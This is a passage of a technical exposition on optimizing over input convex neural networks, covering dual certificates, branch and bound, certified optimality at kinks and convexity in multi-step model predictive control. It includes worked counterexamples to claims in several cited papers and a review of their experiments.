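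with no multiplier negative. Its solution is ν = 2, μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0, with value 6 − 2 = 4. This equals the cost of the best plan, as the duality theorem of linear programming guarantees whenever an optimal plan exists.

Multipliers that meet these conditions give a valid bound even if they aren't the best ones, so a plan that isn't optimal can also have a certificate. The plan (1, 2) costs 5, and the bound of 4 proves that this is at most 1 above the optimum. With ν = 1 and the other multipliers at zero, the bound is only 3, which proves a gap of at most 2. A planner that runs out of time can return its best plan so far with a proven limit on the gap.

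In a deep network, each unit has a multiplier, and Liu, Hu and Peng (2026) derive the permitted values in *Dual Certified White-Box Inference for Input Convex Neural Networks*. The output's multiplier is 1, and each earlier layer's multipliers νᵢ lie between 0 and Wᵢᵀνᵢ₊₁. Every permitted choice of multipliers defines an affine function that never exceeds the network's output, and at each x, some choice gives a function that equals it. If x ranges over a box, the checker makes one pass through the network, then sets each input to whichever of its limits minimizes the affine function. This takes little more computation than evaluating the network.

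A planner can also get a lower bound without solving a linear program for the whole network, because every tangent of a convex function lies below it. In the cooling example, the tangent at (0, 0) is 12 − 3x₁ − 2x₂ and the tangent at (2, 2) is x₁ + 2x₂. Their average is 6 − x₁, the same function as before. Amos and colleagues built their solver on this idea. They note that it provides an optimality gap, which plain gradient descent does not, but in practice they ran a fixed number of steps, typically five.

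### Proving that no plan exists

Now suppose that the equipment can supply only 1 unit per hour, and that the planner must keep the shortfall at or below 0.5. The learned constraint is

ĉ(x) = ReLU(3 − x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 ≤ 0.

A ReLU's output is at least its input, so ĉ(x) ≥ 2.5 − x₁ − x₂. Both x₁ and x₂ are at most 1, so ĉ(x) ≥ 0.5 for every plan, so no plan is acceptable.

Written as a linear program, the constraints include z + x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3, −z ≥ −0.5, −x₁ ≥ −1 and −x₂ ≥ −1. Adding them gives 0 ≥ 0.5, which is false. Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some non-negative multipliers combine them into a contradiction of this kind. A solver can return those multipliers along with the message "infeasible", and a third party can check the result by multiplying and adding.

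A proof that no plan satisfies the learned constraint lets the planner stop searching and switch to a fallback, such as the apartment's ordinary thermostat. But the proof doesn't show that no plan is safe in reality. For the robot that had to stay 0.8 away from a post, the best convex fit would yield a valid certificate that no position satisfies the learned constraint, although both ends of the track are safe.

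### Optimal is not the same as safe

Checking whether a given plan meets ĉ ≤ 0 takes one evaluation of the network, whether or not the network is convex. The plan doesn't have to be optimal to meet this constraint. With the original limits of 2 units per hour, the plans (2, 1) and (2, 2) both keep the shortfall at zero, though the first costs 4 and the second costs 6.

Convexity helps the planner find an acceptable plan. If the other constraints are also convex, the planner can minimise the violation by finding the smallest t with ĉ(x) ≤ t. If the minimum is at most 0, the planner has found an acceptable plan, and if it is above 0, the dual bound proves that none exists. If ĉ is not convex, a downhill search can stop at a local minimum where ĉ is still positive and miss an acceptable plan elsewhere.

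Optimizing a plan can even make it less safe. The optimal plan tends to use up whatever margin the constraints leave, because keeping margin usually raises the objective being minimized. If the real room needs 3.3 units of cooling, the optimal plan (2, 1) falls short by 0.3, while (2, 2), which has a higher objective value, still suffices. A proof that (2, 1) is optimal therefore does not show whether the room will stay cool.

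### When the epigraph form is exact

The linear programs above are exact because a higher value of the output variable never allows a better objective value. In a larger problem, the planner minimises h(x, y) subject to g(x, y) ≤ 0 and y = f̂(x). The epigraph form weakens the equality to y ≥ f̂(x), so the planner may benefit from choosing a y higher than the network's output for that x.

When f̂(x) = |x|, the requirement y ≤ 0.8 and the constraint y ≥ |x| together imply |x| ≤ 0.8, as the designer intended. But if the requirement is y ≥ 0.8, the pair x = 0, y = 0.8 satisfies both inequalities even though the network outputs 0 at x = 0. If this requirement is meant to keep a robot at least 0.8 metres from a post at 0 and the objective is to minimise x², the solver will place the robot on the post and report a minimum of 0. The true minimum is 0.64, at x = ±0.8.

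Liu and colleagues call the epigraph form valid if

- it has the same optimal value as the original problem, and
- its solution satisfies y = f̂(x).

The first condition isn't enough. If the planner minimises y subject to y ≥ 0.8, the original and relaxed problems both have the optimal value 0.8, but x = 0 is still feasible in the relaxed one.

Both conditions can be met whenever h and g never decrease as y increases, because any excess in y can then be removed without raising the cost or breaking a constraint. This covers costs on the output and upper limits on it, but lower limits, equalities and rewards for a high output may break the condition. If the apartment's temperature forecast is a convex function of the cooling, its upper limit of 25 °C therefore meets the condition for a single step, but its lower limit of 22 °C may not. Liu and colleagues concede that validity is hard to judge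 in advance for a given problem, but the planner can easily check it afterwards by running the network at the returned x and comparing the output with y.

### Bounding the network from above

When that comparison fails, the planner also needs an upper bound on y. Liu and colleagues construct one from the corners of the box set by the limits on x. Every point in the box is a weighted average of corners, and because the network is convex, its value at that point is at most the same weighted average of the corner values. The largest such average at each point gives the concave envelope, the lowest concave function on or above the network.

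Liu and colleagues prove that the points between the network and its concave envelope form the convex hull of the network's graph, the smallest convex set that contains every pair (x, f̂(x)). No convex relaxation of the network alone can therefore be tighter. For ordinary ReLU networks, nobody has a tractable description of this hull. The strongest known encoding gives the hull of each unit separately, and combining those hulls can still give a loose description of the whole network.

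For |x| on the interval from −1 to 1, both corner values are 1, so the hull is the filled triangle between |x| and the line y = 1. The false solution x = 0, y = 0.8 lies inside it. The best convex relaxation is therefore still too loose, and the algorithm has to divide the box:

1. Solve the problem with the epigraph form alone.
2. Run the network at the returned x. If its output is within 1% of y, accept the plan.
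3. Otherwise, halve the box along its widest side and solve each half with the upper bound from its own corners.
4. Discard a half if it has no solution, or if its lower bound on the cost is no better than the best plan found so far.

In the example, the right half runs from 0 to 1. The network's values at those endpoints are 0 and 1, so the upper bound is the line y = x, which coincides with the network. The requirement y ≥ 0.8 therefore becomes x ≥ 0.8. The left half works the same way, so one split makes the answer exact. In general, the upper bound approaches the network as the boxes shrink, so the search ends after finitely many splits. If every box is infeasible, the list of boxes and their multipliers is a certificate that the learned problem has no solution, even when the problem contains a lower limit on a convex function.

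This method is called branch and bound. The usual alternative, the mixed-integer encoding, gives every ReLU an on/off variable and branches on those variables. When branching on the inputs, the number of splitting directions doesn't depend on the network's size, but the number of corners doubles with each input. There are 2,048 corners with 11 inputs and more than 33 million with 25.

### Three case studies

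Liu and colleagues compared their algorithm with mixed-integer encodings of the same ICNN and of an ordinary network with the same layers. They used the commercial solver Gurobi and the open-source solver HiGHS, with a limit of one hour per problem.

In the first problem, an aid agency chooses the amounts of 25 foods to meet nutritional requirements at the lowest purchase and transport cost. A network trained on 4,000 examples and validated on another 1,000 predicts how palatable the basket is, and the score must be at least 0.5. Palatability is roughly concave, so the ICNN was trained on the negated score, which turned the requirement into an upper limit on a convex function. The epigraph form was valid for all six network sizes. The algorithm finished at its first step every time and didn't need the corners.

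The ICNN had a lower validation error than the ordinary network at two of the six sizes, but its mean squared error was 19 to 42% higher at the other four. Liu and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they describe the convexity restriction as causing essentially no loss of accuracy here.

The second problem is to route oil from a set of wells through two manifolds to maximise production. One network per well predicts flow from pressure, and another predicts the pressure drop in the pipes that rise from the manifolds. These networks enter the problem through equalities, so the epigraph form isn't valid and the algorithm has to branch. For most wells, the ICNN was about as accurate as the ordinary network, though these errors were measured on the 20 to 26 simulated points used for training. For the rising pipes, the ICNN's mean squared error was about nine times the ordinary network's.

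The third problem is to blend grapes from several suppliers at minimum cost, with a lower limit on each blend's predicted quality. Quality depends on 11 chemical measurements. The two kinds of network were almost equally accurate, with mean squared errors of 0.445 for the ICNN and 0.434 for the ordinary network. Quality looked convex in preliminary tests, so a lower limit on it can make the epigraph form invalid.

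The solve times in seconds were as follows, where "limit" means that the method did not finish within the hour.

| Problem | Solver | ICNN, branching on inputs | ICNN, mixed-integer | Ordinary network, mixed-integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, 2 layers of 50 units | Gurobi | 0.04 | 0.03 | 54 |
| | HiGHS | 0.06 | 0.56 | limit |
| Food, 3 layers of 100 units | Gurobi | 0.05 | 0.12 | limit |
| | HiGHS | 0.07 | 2.4 | limit |
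| Oil, 8 wells | Gurobi | 241 | 34 | 352 |
| | HiGHS | 339 | 1,338 | limit |
| Oil, 11 wells | Gurobi | 2,245 | 200 | 1,660 |
| | HiGHS | limit | limit | limit |
| Wine, 4 blends | Gurobi | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| | HiGHS | 9.9 | 18 | 25 |
| Wine, 5 blends | Gurobi | limit | 204 | 26 |
| | HiGHS | limit | limit | limit |

Where the epigraph form is valid, as in the food problem, convexity can make optimization much faster. On the larger networks, the mixed-integer solvers failed to prove an optimum for the ordinary network within an hour, while solving the ICNN problem took a fraction of a second. The advantage is largely due to the network's shape, since Gurobi solved the mixed-integer version of the ICNN just as easily.

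Where the epigraph form isn't valid, the results are mixed. On the oil problem, branching on the inputs was faster than the mixed-integer encoding of the same ICNN with HiGHS, but seven to fourteen times slower with Gurobi for eight or more wells. On the largest wine problem, which involves five networks with 11 inputs each, branching examined about 72,000 boxes without finding a plan. Gurobi also solved that problem faster with the ordinary network than with the ICNN. Liu and colleagues identify the number of inputs as the main limit on their method.

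These times don't show which plan is better in reality. For eight wells, the proven optimum was 1.215 with the ICNNs and 1.288 with the ordinary networks. Liu and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences between the trained networks. Both figures are predicted production, and each is optimal only for its own model.

### Tolerances

Solvers compute with rounded numbers and accept small constraint violations, typically around one part in a million, so a careful user checks their answers separately.

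A dual bound is easy to repair when the solver's answer is slightly off. Suppose the solver returns ν = 1.99 in the cooling example instead of 2. The bound becomes 5.97 − 0.99x₁ + 0.01x₂, whose lowest value within the limits is 3.99, which is slightly weaker than 4 but still valid. For a learned constraint, the planner can require ĉ(x) ≤ −0.00001 instead of ĉ(x) ≤ 0, then evaluate the network at the final plan to check that the original constraint holds. Whether a proof of infeasibility can be trusted depends on the size of the contradiction, because rounding could easily produce 0 ≥ 10⁻⁹ but not 0 ≥ 0.5.

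The branch-and-bound algorithm has a much looser tolerance of 1%. If a plan needs an output of at least 0.8, the algorithm can accept one whose true output is only 0.7921. This probably explains why it reported a cost of 1.2552 for one wine blend when the mixed-integer optimum for the same network was 1.2601. No blend that meets the quality limit can cost less than the exact optimum, so the accepted blend most likely fell slightly short of the limit. Tightening the limit in advance by a little more than 1% would prevent this, but the blend would cost somewhat more.

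### Optima at a kink

Many planners use gradients instead of linear programs because each step takes little compute. For a smooth convex function, a zero gradient proves that a point is optimal, but a ReLU network often has its minimum at a kink, where the gradient is undefined.

The function F(x) = max(x, −2x) has its minimum at 0. Automatic differentiation, the standard way for software to compute gradients, follows whichever branch the program executed. At 0 it can return 1, the slope of the branch x. A planner that relies on this slope will treat 0 as not optimal and move left, where F rises at a rate of 2. If it returned −2, the slope of the other branch, the planner would move right, where F also rises.

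Whether x = 0 is a global minimum depends on the set of all slopes g for which the line F(0) + gx stays on or below F. This set is the interval from −2 to 1, which contains 0, so x = 0 is a global minimum. The slopes come from the multipliers of the previous subsections. Written as a network, F(x) = −2x + 3·ReLU(x). At the kink, the multiplier ν can take any value from 0 to 3 and the slope is −2 + ν, so ν = 2 gives a slope of zero.

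Liu, Hu and Peng extend this to deep networks and constrained problems with a method called dual-certified inference. After evaluating the network once, the method works backwards through its units and assigns each a multiplier. The multiplier is 0 if the input to the unit's ReLU is negative, the largest permitted value if the input is positive, and any value in between if the input is exactly 0. This gives every valid slope of the network at the current plan. The method then finds the slope and the term from the active constraints whose sum is closest to zero. The length of that sum, called the residual, is zero exactly when the plan is a global optimum.

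In the cooling example, the optimal plan (2, 1) lies on the kink, where the available slopes are (1 − ν, 2 − ν). With ν = 2 the slope is (−1, 0), and the limit x₁ ≤ 2 contributes (1, 0), so the sum is zero. The same multipliers solved the dual. Automatic differentiation would return either (1, 2) or (−3, −2), and neither slope shows that the plan is optimal.

If the residual isn't zero, it gives a direction that lowers the objective. The method steps in that direction, with a slower but more reliable step as a fallback. Only units at a kink and active limits add unknowns to this calculation, so the number of variables doesn't grow with the rest of the network. The method assumes that at least one permitted plan exists, so it can't prove that none exists.

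Liu, Hu and Peng first tested the method on 24 artificial problems whose minimum lies at a kink, with two starts on each. It found the optimum in all 48 runs. L-BFGS, a widely used gradient method, failed the strict success criteria in every run, although its objective value was typically close to the optimum. A general solver applied to the full dual formulation also succeeded in every run and was faster, averaging 0.09 seconds compared with 0.67 for the quicker version of the new method.

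The order reversed on a more realistic task, in which a network predicts the daily cost of running a battery in the Swedish electricity market and the planner chooses 12 numbers that shape the schedule. Over 90 such problems, the new method took a median of 3.09 milliseconds and the general solver took 241 milliseconds. Both solved every problem. A version of L-BFGS that handles limits took 7 milliseconds but stopped at a wrong answer in 5.6% of cases. These tests counted a problem as solved if the residual was at most 0.00002, since rounded arithmetic can't be expected to give exact zeros.

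Liu, Hu and Peng then calculated what the schedules would have cost on each of 363 days in 2019, using the actual demand and wind. Of 1,089 plans from three trained networks, 99.1% were certified optimal for the learned cost. On average, the plans cost 2.17 more per day, in the study's units, than the best schedule chosen with hindsight. Leaving the battery idle cost only 1.16 more than that schedule, and a planner that put ordinary forecasts into the known cost formula came within 0.01 of it. The average for the certified plans alone was also 2.17, so the extra cost came from the networks' errors about the real cost, which can't be found by certifying that a plan is optimal for the learned cost.

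## Does convexity survive predictions over several time steps?

The certificates above cover a network that forecasts the consequences of a plan in one pass. An MPC planner needs forecasts for many steps, and the easiest way to get them is to reuse a one-step network, feeding each forecast back in as an input until the end of the horizon. An ICNN used this way can stop being convex at the second step. An extra rule on the signs of the weights prevents this, but it excludes many ordinary systems and doesn't help with lower limits on a state. Two of the papers that developed the rule also make false claims about state limits, which can be disproved with examples small enough to check by hand.

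### Feeding a forecast back

Suppose a network forecasts the next state from the current state x and the control u as

f̂(x, u) = |u| − x.

This is an ICNN. A hidden unit supplies |u|, and −x enters through a skip connection, where weights can have either sign. From a starting state of 0, the forecasts for two steps are

- x₁ = |u₀|,
- x₂ = |u₁| − |u₀|.

The forecast x₁ is convex in the controls, but x₂ isn't, because as a function of u₀ it has a peak at 0. Suppose the planner minimizes x₂ with u₀ between −1 and 2. With u₁ = 0, the best choice is u₀ = 2, which gives x₂ = −2. A downhill search that starts at u₀ = −0.5 stops at u₀ = −1, where x₂ is −1. Bünning and colleagues make the same point with x₁ = x₀² + u₀², which becomes concave when multiplied by a weight of −1.

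Convexity is lost here because of the minus sign in front of x. If f̂ is convex and never falls as x rises, the second forecast stays convex. The layer-by-layer proof for an ICNN applies, with time steps in place of layers, and it also covers x₃, x₄ and so on.

An engineer can enforce the condition by making every weight on the fed-back state non-negative, including those on skip connections. The weights on the controls can have either sign, because the planner sets the controls directly and a linear function of them is convex whatever its slope.

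### Two constructions

Chen and colleagues applied this idea to a recurrent network, which carries a memory z from one step to the next:

- zₜ = σ₁(Uûₜ + Wzₜ₋₁ + D₂ûₜ₋₁),
- yₜ = σ₂(Vzₜ + D₁zₜ₋₁ + D₃ûₜ).

Here y is the output, σ₁ and σ₂ are convex non-decreasing activations, and all six weight matrices are non-negative. The input û contains both u and −u, as described earlier, which lets the forecast fall as a control rises. Chen and colleagues deliberately don't duplicate the state, so the forecast can't fall as a state rises.

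Bünning and colleagues use an ordinary feedforward network instead, which has no memory and fewer parameters. They make all the weights on hidden units and inputs non-negative and don't duplicate anything, so their forecast can't fall as a control rises either. This suits a room, where u is the heat added (negative during cooling) and more heat never makes the room colder.

The partially convex version used by Bünning and colleagues needs one more change. In the design of Amos and colleagues, multipliers βᵢ computed from the context scale the convex inputs, and these multipliers can be negative. A negative multiplier would turn a convex forecast that is fed back as an input into a concave one, just as a negative weight would, so Bünning and colleagues replace negative multipliers with zero. They also treat the temperature difference between the bedroom and the living room as context and hold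 it constant over the horizon, so the network needn't be convex in it. This keeps the learned problem convex but introduces a known inaccuracy into the forecast, because the difference changes when the bedroom cools.

The repair is easy to undo by accident. *Real-Time Machine-Learning-Based Optimization Using Input Convex Long Short-Term Memory Network* (Wang, Yu and Wu, 2023) duplicates every input, including the states. When the network in its solar power planner predicts the second minute, its inputs include both its own forecast for the first minute and the negative of that forecast. A positive weight on −x₁ has the same effect as a negative weight on x₁, which brings back the problem of |u| − x. *Input Convex Encoder-Only Transformer for Computationally Efficient Model Predictive Control* describes this mistake and avoids it by duplicating only the controls.

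A planner can also avoid feeding predictions back into the model. *Fast Explicit Machine Learning-Based Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Processes* trains a separate ICNN for each step of the horizon. The network for step k takes the measured state and the first k controls and predicts the state k steps ahead. No network takes another's output as input, so the sign rule isn't needed. This requires more training, and the networks for later steps must fit functions that have more controls as inputs and may be less convex.

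### Memory that multiplies

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with gates, which are numbers that multiply its memory to control how much of it is kept. Products can break convexity, as the function d·x showed earlier. Wang and colleagues therefore require the gates to share their weights up to non-negative scaling factors, all weights to be non-negative, and the activations inside the cell to be convex, non-decreasing and non-negative.

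Their proof examines the curvature of the output with respect to the input at one time step while the other inputs stay constant. A planner that chooses controls for several steps needs the output to be convex in all of them together, and the conditions don't guarantee that. A cell with a single unit is enough to show it. Let the gates on new content and on the output equal 1, and let both the forget gate and the new content equal the ReLU of the current input. After an input a, the memory is ReLU(a). After a further input b, it is

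ReLU(b)·ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) = ReLU(b)·(1 + ReLU(a)).

This equals 0 at (a, b) = (2, 0) and 2 at (0, 2). At the midpoint, (1, 1), it equals 2, but a convex function could be at most 1 there. The cell therefore meets every condition, but its output isn't convex in the two inputs. A trained network of this kind may still be convex where the planner uses it, but its design doesn't guarantee that.

The input-convex transformer also multiplies two factors, but both are functions of the same quantity z. For z ≥ 0, each factor is non-negative, non-decreasing and convex in z, so their product is non-decreasing and convex in z. Since z is convex in all the inputs together, so is the product. The design leaves out layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step in transformers, because it generally destroys convexity. The paper's proof that the planning problem is convex therefore holds for the transformer.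 The paper also claims this result for the convex LSTM, but the one-unit cell is a counterexample.

### Costs that fall as the state rises

A convex forecast alone doesn't make the planning cost convex in the actions. Chen and colleagues also require the cost to be convex and non-decreasing in the predicted states. Their robot experiments don't meet this condition because the robots earn reward for speed. The cost is negative speed plus a small penalty on effort, so it falls as the predicted speed rises.

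Suppose a convex network predicts a speed of max(u, −2u) for a control u between −1 and 1. The prediction is 1 at u = 1, 0 at u = 0 and 2 at u = −1. A planner that minimises −speed and starts at u = 0.5 moves to u = 1 and stops, although the predicted speed at u = −1 is twice as high. Chen and colleagues argue that this problem is convex because the reward is concave in the states and controls. That would be enough if the state were a linear function of the controls. When the state is a nonlinear convex function of the controls, its negative is concave, so minimising that negative is a nonconvex problem.

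Quadratic costs, which are standard in control, cause a similar difficulty because x² falls as x rises from −1 to 0. For example, the forecast x = u² − 1 is convex in u, but the cost (u² − 1)² is not, since it is 0 at u = ±1 and 1 at u = 0. *Fast Explicit Machine Learning-Based Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Processes* solves this by training the network to predict |x|. The cost is the same, since |x|² = x², and the square of a non-negative convex function is convex. With several states, the paper requires the cost to be a sum of squared states with positive weights and no products of different states.

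Wang and colleagues state a looser condition that doesn't guarantee convexity. It allows any positive semidefinite matrix, meaning any quadratic cost that is never negative. For example, if the two predicted values are u² and 1, both are convex and non-negative, but the squared difference between them, (u² − 1)², is a permitted cost that isn't convex in u. The matrix in their reactor experiment has no negative entries, which rules out this particular failure.

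Predicting |x| loses the sign of the state, so the forecast can't serve as the input for the next step. The explicit method therefore trains one network per step. The true |x| must also be close to convex in the controls, or the network will fit it badly.

The transformer's proof assumes that electricity prices are never negative. At a negative price, the bill falls as predicted consumption rises, and that term of the cost becomes concave.

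### Limits that a state must stay above

Chen and colleagues' planning problem can be nonconvex even when the sets of permitted states and permitted controls are both convex, contrary to what they write. Their own example of a convex network, |u|, shows why. If the predicted state is |u| and must be at least 1, the permitted states form a half-line, which is convex. The controls −1 and 1 satisfy this constraint but their midpoint, 0, doesn't, so the set of feasible controls isn't convex.

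If the set of permitted states is convex and contains every state that lies below a permitted one, the midpoint of two permitted plans is also permitted. The forecast for the midpoint is at most the average of the two plans' forecasts. That average is permitted because the set is convex, and the midpoint's forecast is permitted because it is no higher than the average. An upper limit on a temperature gives a set that meets both conditions. A lower limit doesn't, and neither does a limit on how much warmer one room may be than another.

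This gap affects the paper's main experiment, which keeps an office building between 19 and 24 °C. The argument covers the upper limit but not the lower one. *Fast Explicit Machine Learning-Based Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Processes* makes the same assumption about convex state sets. Wang and colleagues impose lower limits of 11.7 volts on a battery and 10 volts on a solar panel, also without an argument that covers them.

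Bünning and colleagues noticed this problem with superlevel sets, but argue that their own networks escape it because they are non-decreasing as well as convex. For one control they are right, because if a non-decreasing function reaches a level at some u, it stays at or above that level for every larger u. But a planner with a horizon of several steps has several controls. Take the model

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + max(0, uₖ),

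which is convex, non-decreasing and easy to build with non-negative weights. Starting from 0, the state after two steps is max(0, u₀) + max(0, u₁). Suppose it must be at least 1. The plans (1, −5) and (−5, 1) both reach exactly 1, but their midpoint (−2, −2) gives 0. The permitted set isn't convex.

The large negative controls aren't essential. In the apartment, each control lay between −0.6 and 0 kWh. The function max(0, u₀ + 0.3) + max(0, u₁ + 0.3) equals 0.3 at (0, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0), but 0 at their midpoint.

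A planner can still handle many lower limits by leaving them out, solving the remaining convex problem, and then checking whether the plan's forecasts stay above them. If they do, the plan is also a global optimum of the full problem, because adding a constraint can never lower the minimum. This will often succeed in a cooling problem, since cooling uses energy and nothing rewards overcooling. The transformer planner leaves the lower limit out for that reason. According to its paper, the cost of cooling and the limits on the thermostat settings discourage overcooling but give no hard guarantee against it. If the check fails, the planner needs a search such as the branch-and-bound method described earlier, which takes much more computation.

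### Penalties instead of limits

Replacing a limit with a penalty, as the apartment's planner did, keeps the problem convex if the limit is an upper limit on a convex forecast. The overshoot ε only has to satisfy ε ≥ f̂ − limit and ε ≥ 0. Both constraints are convex, and so is a penalty such as 100ε².

For a lower limit, the shortfall is max(0, limit − f̂), and −f̂ is concave. Bünning and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the problem nonconvex, but argue that the objective is still quasiconvex and that many solvers can therefore find its global optimum. The two-step model above is again a counterexample. With a lower limit of 1, the shortfall is 0 at (1, −5) and at (−5, 1) but 1 at their midpoint, so the plans with no shortfall don't form a convex set.

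The claim can fail with a single control too, once the objective includes energy. Let f̂(u) = max(0, u − 1), a heater whose first unit of energy has no effect, and let the lower limit be 1. With the penalty weight that Bünning and colleagues chose, the objective is u² + 100ε². Its values are:

| Control u | Forecast | Shortfall ε | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 101 |
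| 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

A downhill search that starts at 0 stays there, because a small amount of heating uses energy without reducing the shortfall, so the search misses a plan with an objective value of 4. The shortfall and u² are each quasiconvex here, but their weighted sum isn't.

The apartment experiments probably didn't have this problem. The planner could only cool, so using less energy and avoiding low temperatures both required less cooling. But the paper's argument doesn't prove that the planner finds the global optimum, and the solver, a direct-search method called COBYLA, doesn't provide a dual certificate that would show whether each plan is globally optimal.

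### What the sign rule excludes

A mass on a spring is one of the simplest systems in physics. With position p and velocity v, a short time step gives

- pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + 0.1vₖ,
- vₖ₊₁ = vₖ − 0.1pₖ + uₖ.

The spring model is linear, so a planner that uses its equations directly gets a convex problem over any horizon. A network that satisfies the sign rule can't represent this model, because the next velocity falls as the position rises. Chen and colleagues concede that their networks can't represent all linear systems, but expect little loss because the network also takes several earlier states as input. Earlier states don't necessarily help, though, because without a control force the spring's position satisfies pₖ₊₂ = 2pₖ₊₁ − 1.01pₖ, which still has a negative weight.

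The rule can allow or exclude the same system depending on what the network predicts. Let xₖ be how much warmer a room is than the outdoors, and suppose xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ + uₖ. A network that predicts the next value of x needs a weight of 0.9, which the rule allows. A network that predicts the change in x needs −0.1xₖ + uₖ, and the rule forbids the −0.1, even though both networks would give the same forecast of the next temperature.

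Bünning and colleagues' network predicts the change in bedroom temperature, and one of its inputs is the temperature difference between the bedroom and the outdoors. If this means bedroom minus outdoors, the network can't learn that a warmer room loses heat faster. If it means outdoors minus bedroom, the network receives the negative of its own earlier forecast, which breaks the convexity argument. The network would avoid both problems if it still predicted the change but was required only to ensure that xₖ plus the change never falls as xₖ rises.

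This may help explain why networks with only the original ICNN restrictions had a lower median error than non-decreasing networks on the apartment's data, both one hour and six hours ahead. The result surprised the researchers, who expected non-decreasing networks to suit buildings because more heat means a higher temperature. They suggest that the original design better captures how heat from occupants and sunshine varies with the time of day, which is also plausible.

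The rule also excludes some functions that would be perfectly safe to feed back. If two states are convex in the controls, the larger of the two is convex as well, so a network could compute max(x₁, x₂) at every step without losing convexity. But the earlier result of Bakaev and colleagues rules out even an approximation by ReLU networks with only non-negative weights, and a short calculation gives the size of the error. Raising x₂ can't lower the slope of such a network g with respect to x₁, so the increase in g from x₁ = 0 to x₁ = 1 is at least as large when x₂ = 1 as when x₂ = 0:

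g(1, 1) − g(0, 1) ≥ g(1, 0) − g(0, 0).

Rearranging gives g(1, 1) + g(0, 0) ≥ g(1, 0) + g(0, 1). The function max(x₁, x₂) violates this, because the left-hand side is 1 + 0 and the right-hand side is 1 + 1. If g is within e of max(x₁, x₂) at all four corners, the left-hand side is at most 1 + 2e and the right-hand side is at least 2 − 2e. So 1 + 2e ≥ 2 − 2e, which means e is at least 1/4.

No network of this kind, whatever its size, can achieve an error below 1/4. The function 1/4 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 achieves that error, so the best fit under this measure is a flat plane without the kink. Adding negated copies of the inputs removes the obstacle for controls, since max(u₁, u₂) = u₂ + ReLU(u₁ − u₂) needs only −u₂ as an extra input, but this can't be done for states. A better repair is a unit that outputs the largest of several hidden values, which *Fast Explicit Machine Learning-Based Model Predictive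 Control of Nonlinear Processes* lists among the suitable activations. The unit's output never falls as its inputs rise, so it satisfies the rule, and it computes the maximum exactly.

The sign rule restricts the model but makes one kind of error easier to control. If f̂ never underestimates the next state when it starts from the true current state, and is also non-decreasing in the state, its forecasts stay at or above the truth over the whole horizon. This is because a forecast that is too high at one step cannot lower the forecast at the next. Any upper limit that holds for the forecasts therefore holds for the real system too. Without the sign rule, an overestimate at one step can become an underestimate at the next, as it would with |u| − x. Showing that f̂ never underestimates a single step is difficult, and convexity doesn't help with that.

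### What the experiments measured

None of the following experiments tested whether a system stayed within safety limits. Two measured comfort, which at least involves comparing the resulting temperature with a limit. The others measured speed, energy or how well the system reached a target.

| Study | Test system | Results cover |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Four simulated robots | Reward, computing time |
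| Chen and colleagues | Simulated office building | Energy, steadiness of settings |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated solar power system with recorded weather | Tracking of demand, solving time |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated chemical reactor | Convergence, solving time |
| *Fast Explicit Machine Learning-Based Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Processes* | Simulated chemical reactor | Convergence, solving time |
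| *Input Convex Encoder-Only Transformer for Computationally Efficient Model Predictive Control* | Two simulated buildings | Electricity cost, comfort, solving time |
| Bünning and colleagues | Two bedrooms in an occupied apartment | Comfort |

Chen and colleagues tested their method on a swimmer, a half-cheetah, a hopper and an ant in the physics simulator MuJoCo. A convex network with two hidden layers of 512 units predicted the robots' movements, and a gradient method chose the controls. The comparison method trained an ordinary network, tried 100 random control sequences and kept the best. Averaged over three random seeds, the convex method earned more reward on all four robots at every horizon tested.

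For the swimmer task with the longest horizon, the whole procedure took 36 minutes with the convex network, 40 minutes with 100 random sequences and 169 minutes with 1,000. The paper's claim of a fivefold saving therefore holds only against 1,000 sequences. The methods differ in both the network and the way they search, so the higher reward could come from using gradients. It isn't evidence of global optimality, because the cost falls as the swimmer's speed rises.

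Their office building test is a fairer comparison, because they used a gradient method on both kinds of network. They simulated a standard 16-zone building in EnergyPlus and planned six hours ahead in ten-minute steps. The convex recurrent network cut energy use by 23.25%, the ordinary recurrent network by 11.73% and the linear circuit model by 4.07%. The convex network also produced steady temperature settings, while the ordinary network's jumped around. The ordinary network was slightly more accurate on test data, so the convex network's larger savings plausibly come from easier optimisation.

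What the saving means for the occupants is less clear. When Chen and colleagues removed the temperature limits, the planner cut energy use at peak hours by more than 80%. A planner that breaks the limits can therefore look very efficient, so an energy figure is convincing only when reported with the room temperatures.

Wang and colleagues' solar experiment shows that a convex model can be much less accurate than an ordinary one. The planner adjusts a converter once a minute so that the current from solar panels matches the demand of a factory in Singapore. The experiment used recorded sunshine and panel temperatures from one day, randomly generated demand and a physical model in place of the real equipment. The planner found each plan at least four times faster with the convex LSTM than with an ordinary LSTM, but the convex LSTM's mean squared error on test data was about 46 times as high.

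The true current peaks when the converter setting is near 0.5, and a convex function can't have such a peak. The convex planner therefore kept its settings close to the upper limit of 0.95, which looked best according to the learned model, and followed demand less closely. Wang and colleagues consider the tracking acceptable because the grid and the battery can make up any difference, though at a cost to the factory, but a quantity with a safety limit would have no such backup.

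In Wang and colleagues' reactor experiment, the planner had to bring a chemical reaction to an unstable operating point and hold it there. With the convex LSTM, it succeeded from all 15 starting points and needed 40.0% less solving time on average than with the ordinary LSTM. The convex LSTM was also the fastest of the four networks from 13 of the 15 points. But in the runs that the paper describes in detail, planning with the convex LSTM took more than 700 seconds in total, while planning with the reactor's known equations took about 2 seconds.

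*Fast Explicit Machine Learning-Based Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Processes* tested a similar reactor from four starting points. Before operation, its method divides the possible states and controls into small regions, approximates the network by a linear function in each, and stores the best control for every region. During operation, it only has to evaluate stored candidates with the original network and pick the best one. With convex networks, the planner reached the target from all four points and always took less than a second. With ordinary networks, it exceeded the limit of 36 seconds as the reactor approached the target, and the simulation stopped.

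Here too, the convex networks were faster but less accurate than the ordinary ones. The plans are also only approximately optimal for the learned problem. The stored candidates come from linear approximations with an error tolerance of 15%, so the best candidate may be somewhat worse than the best plan.

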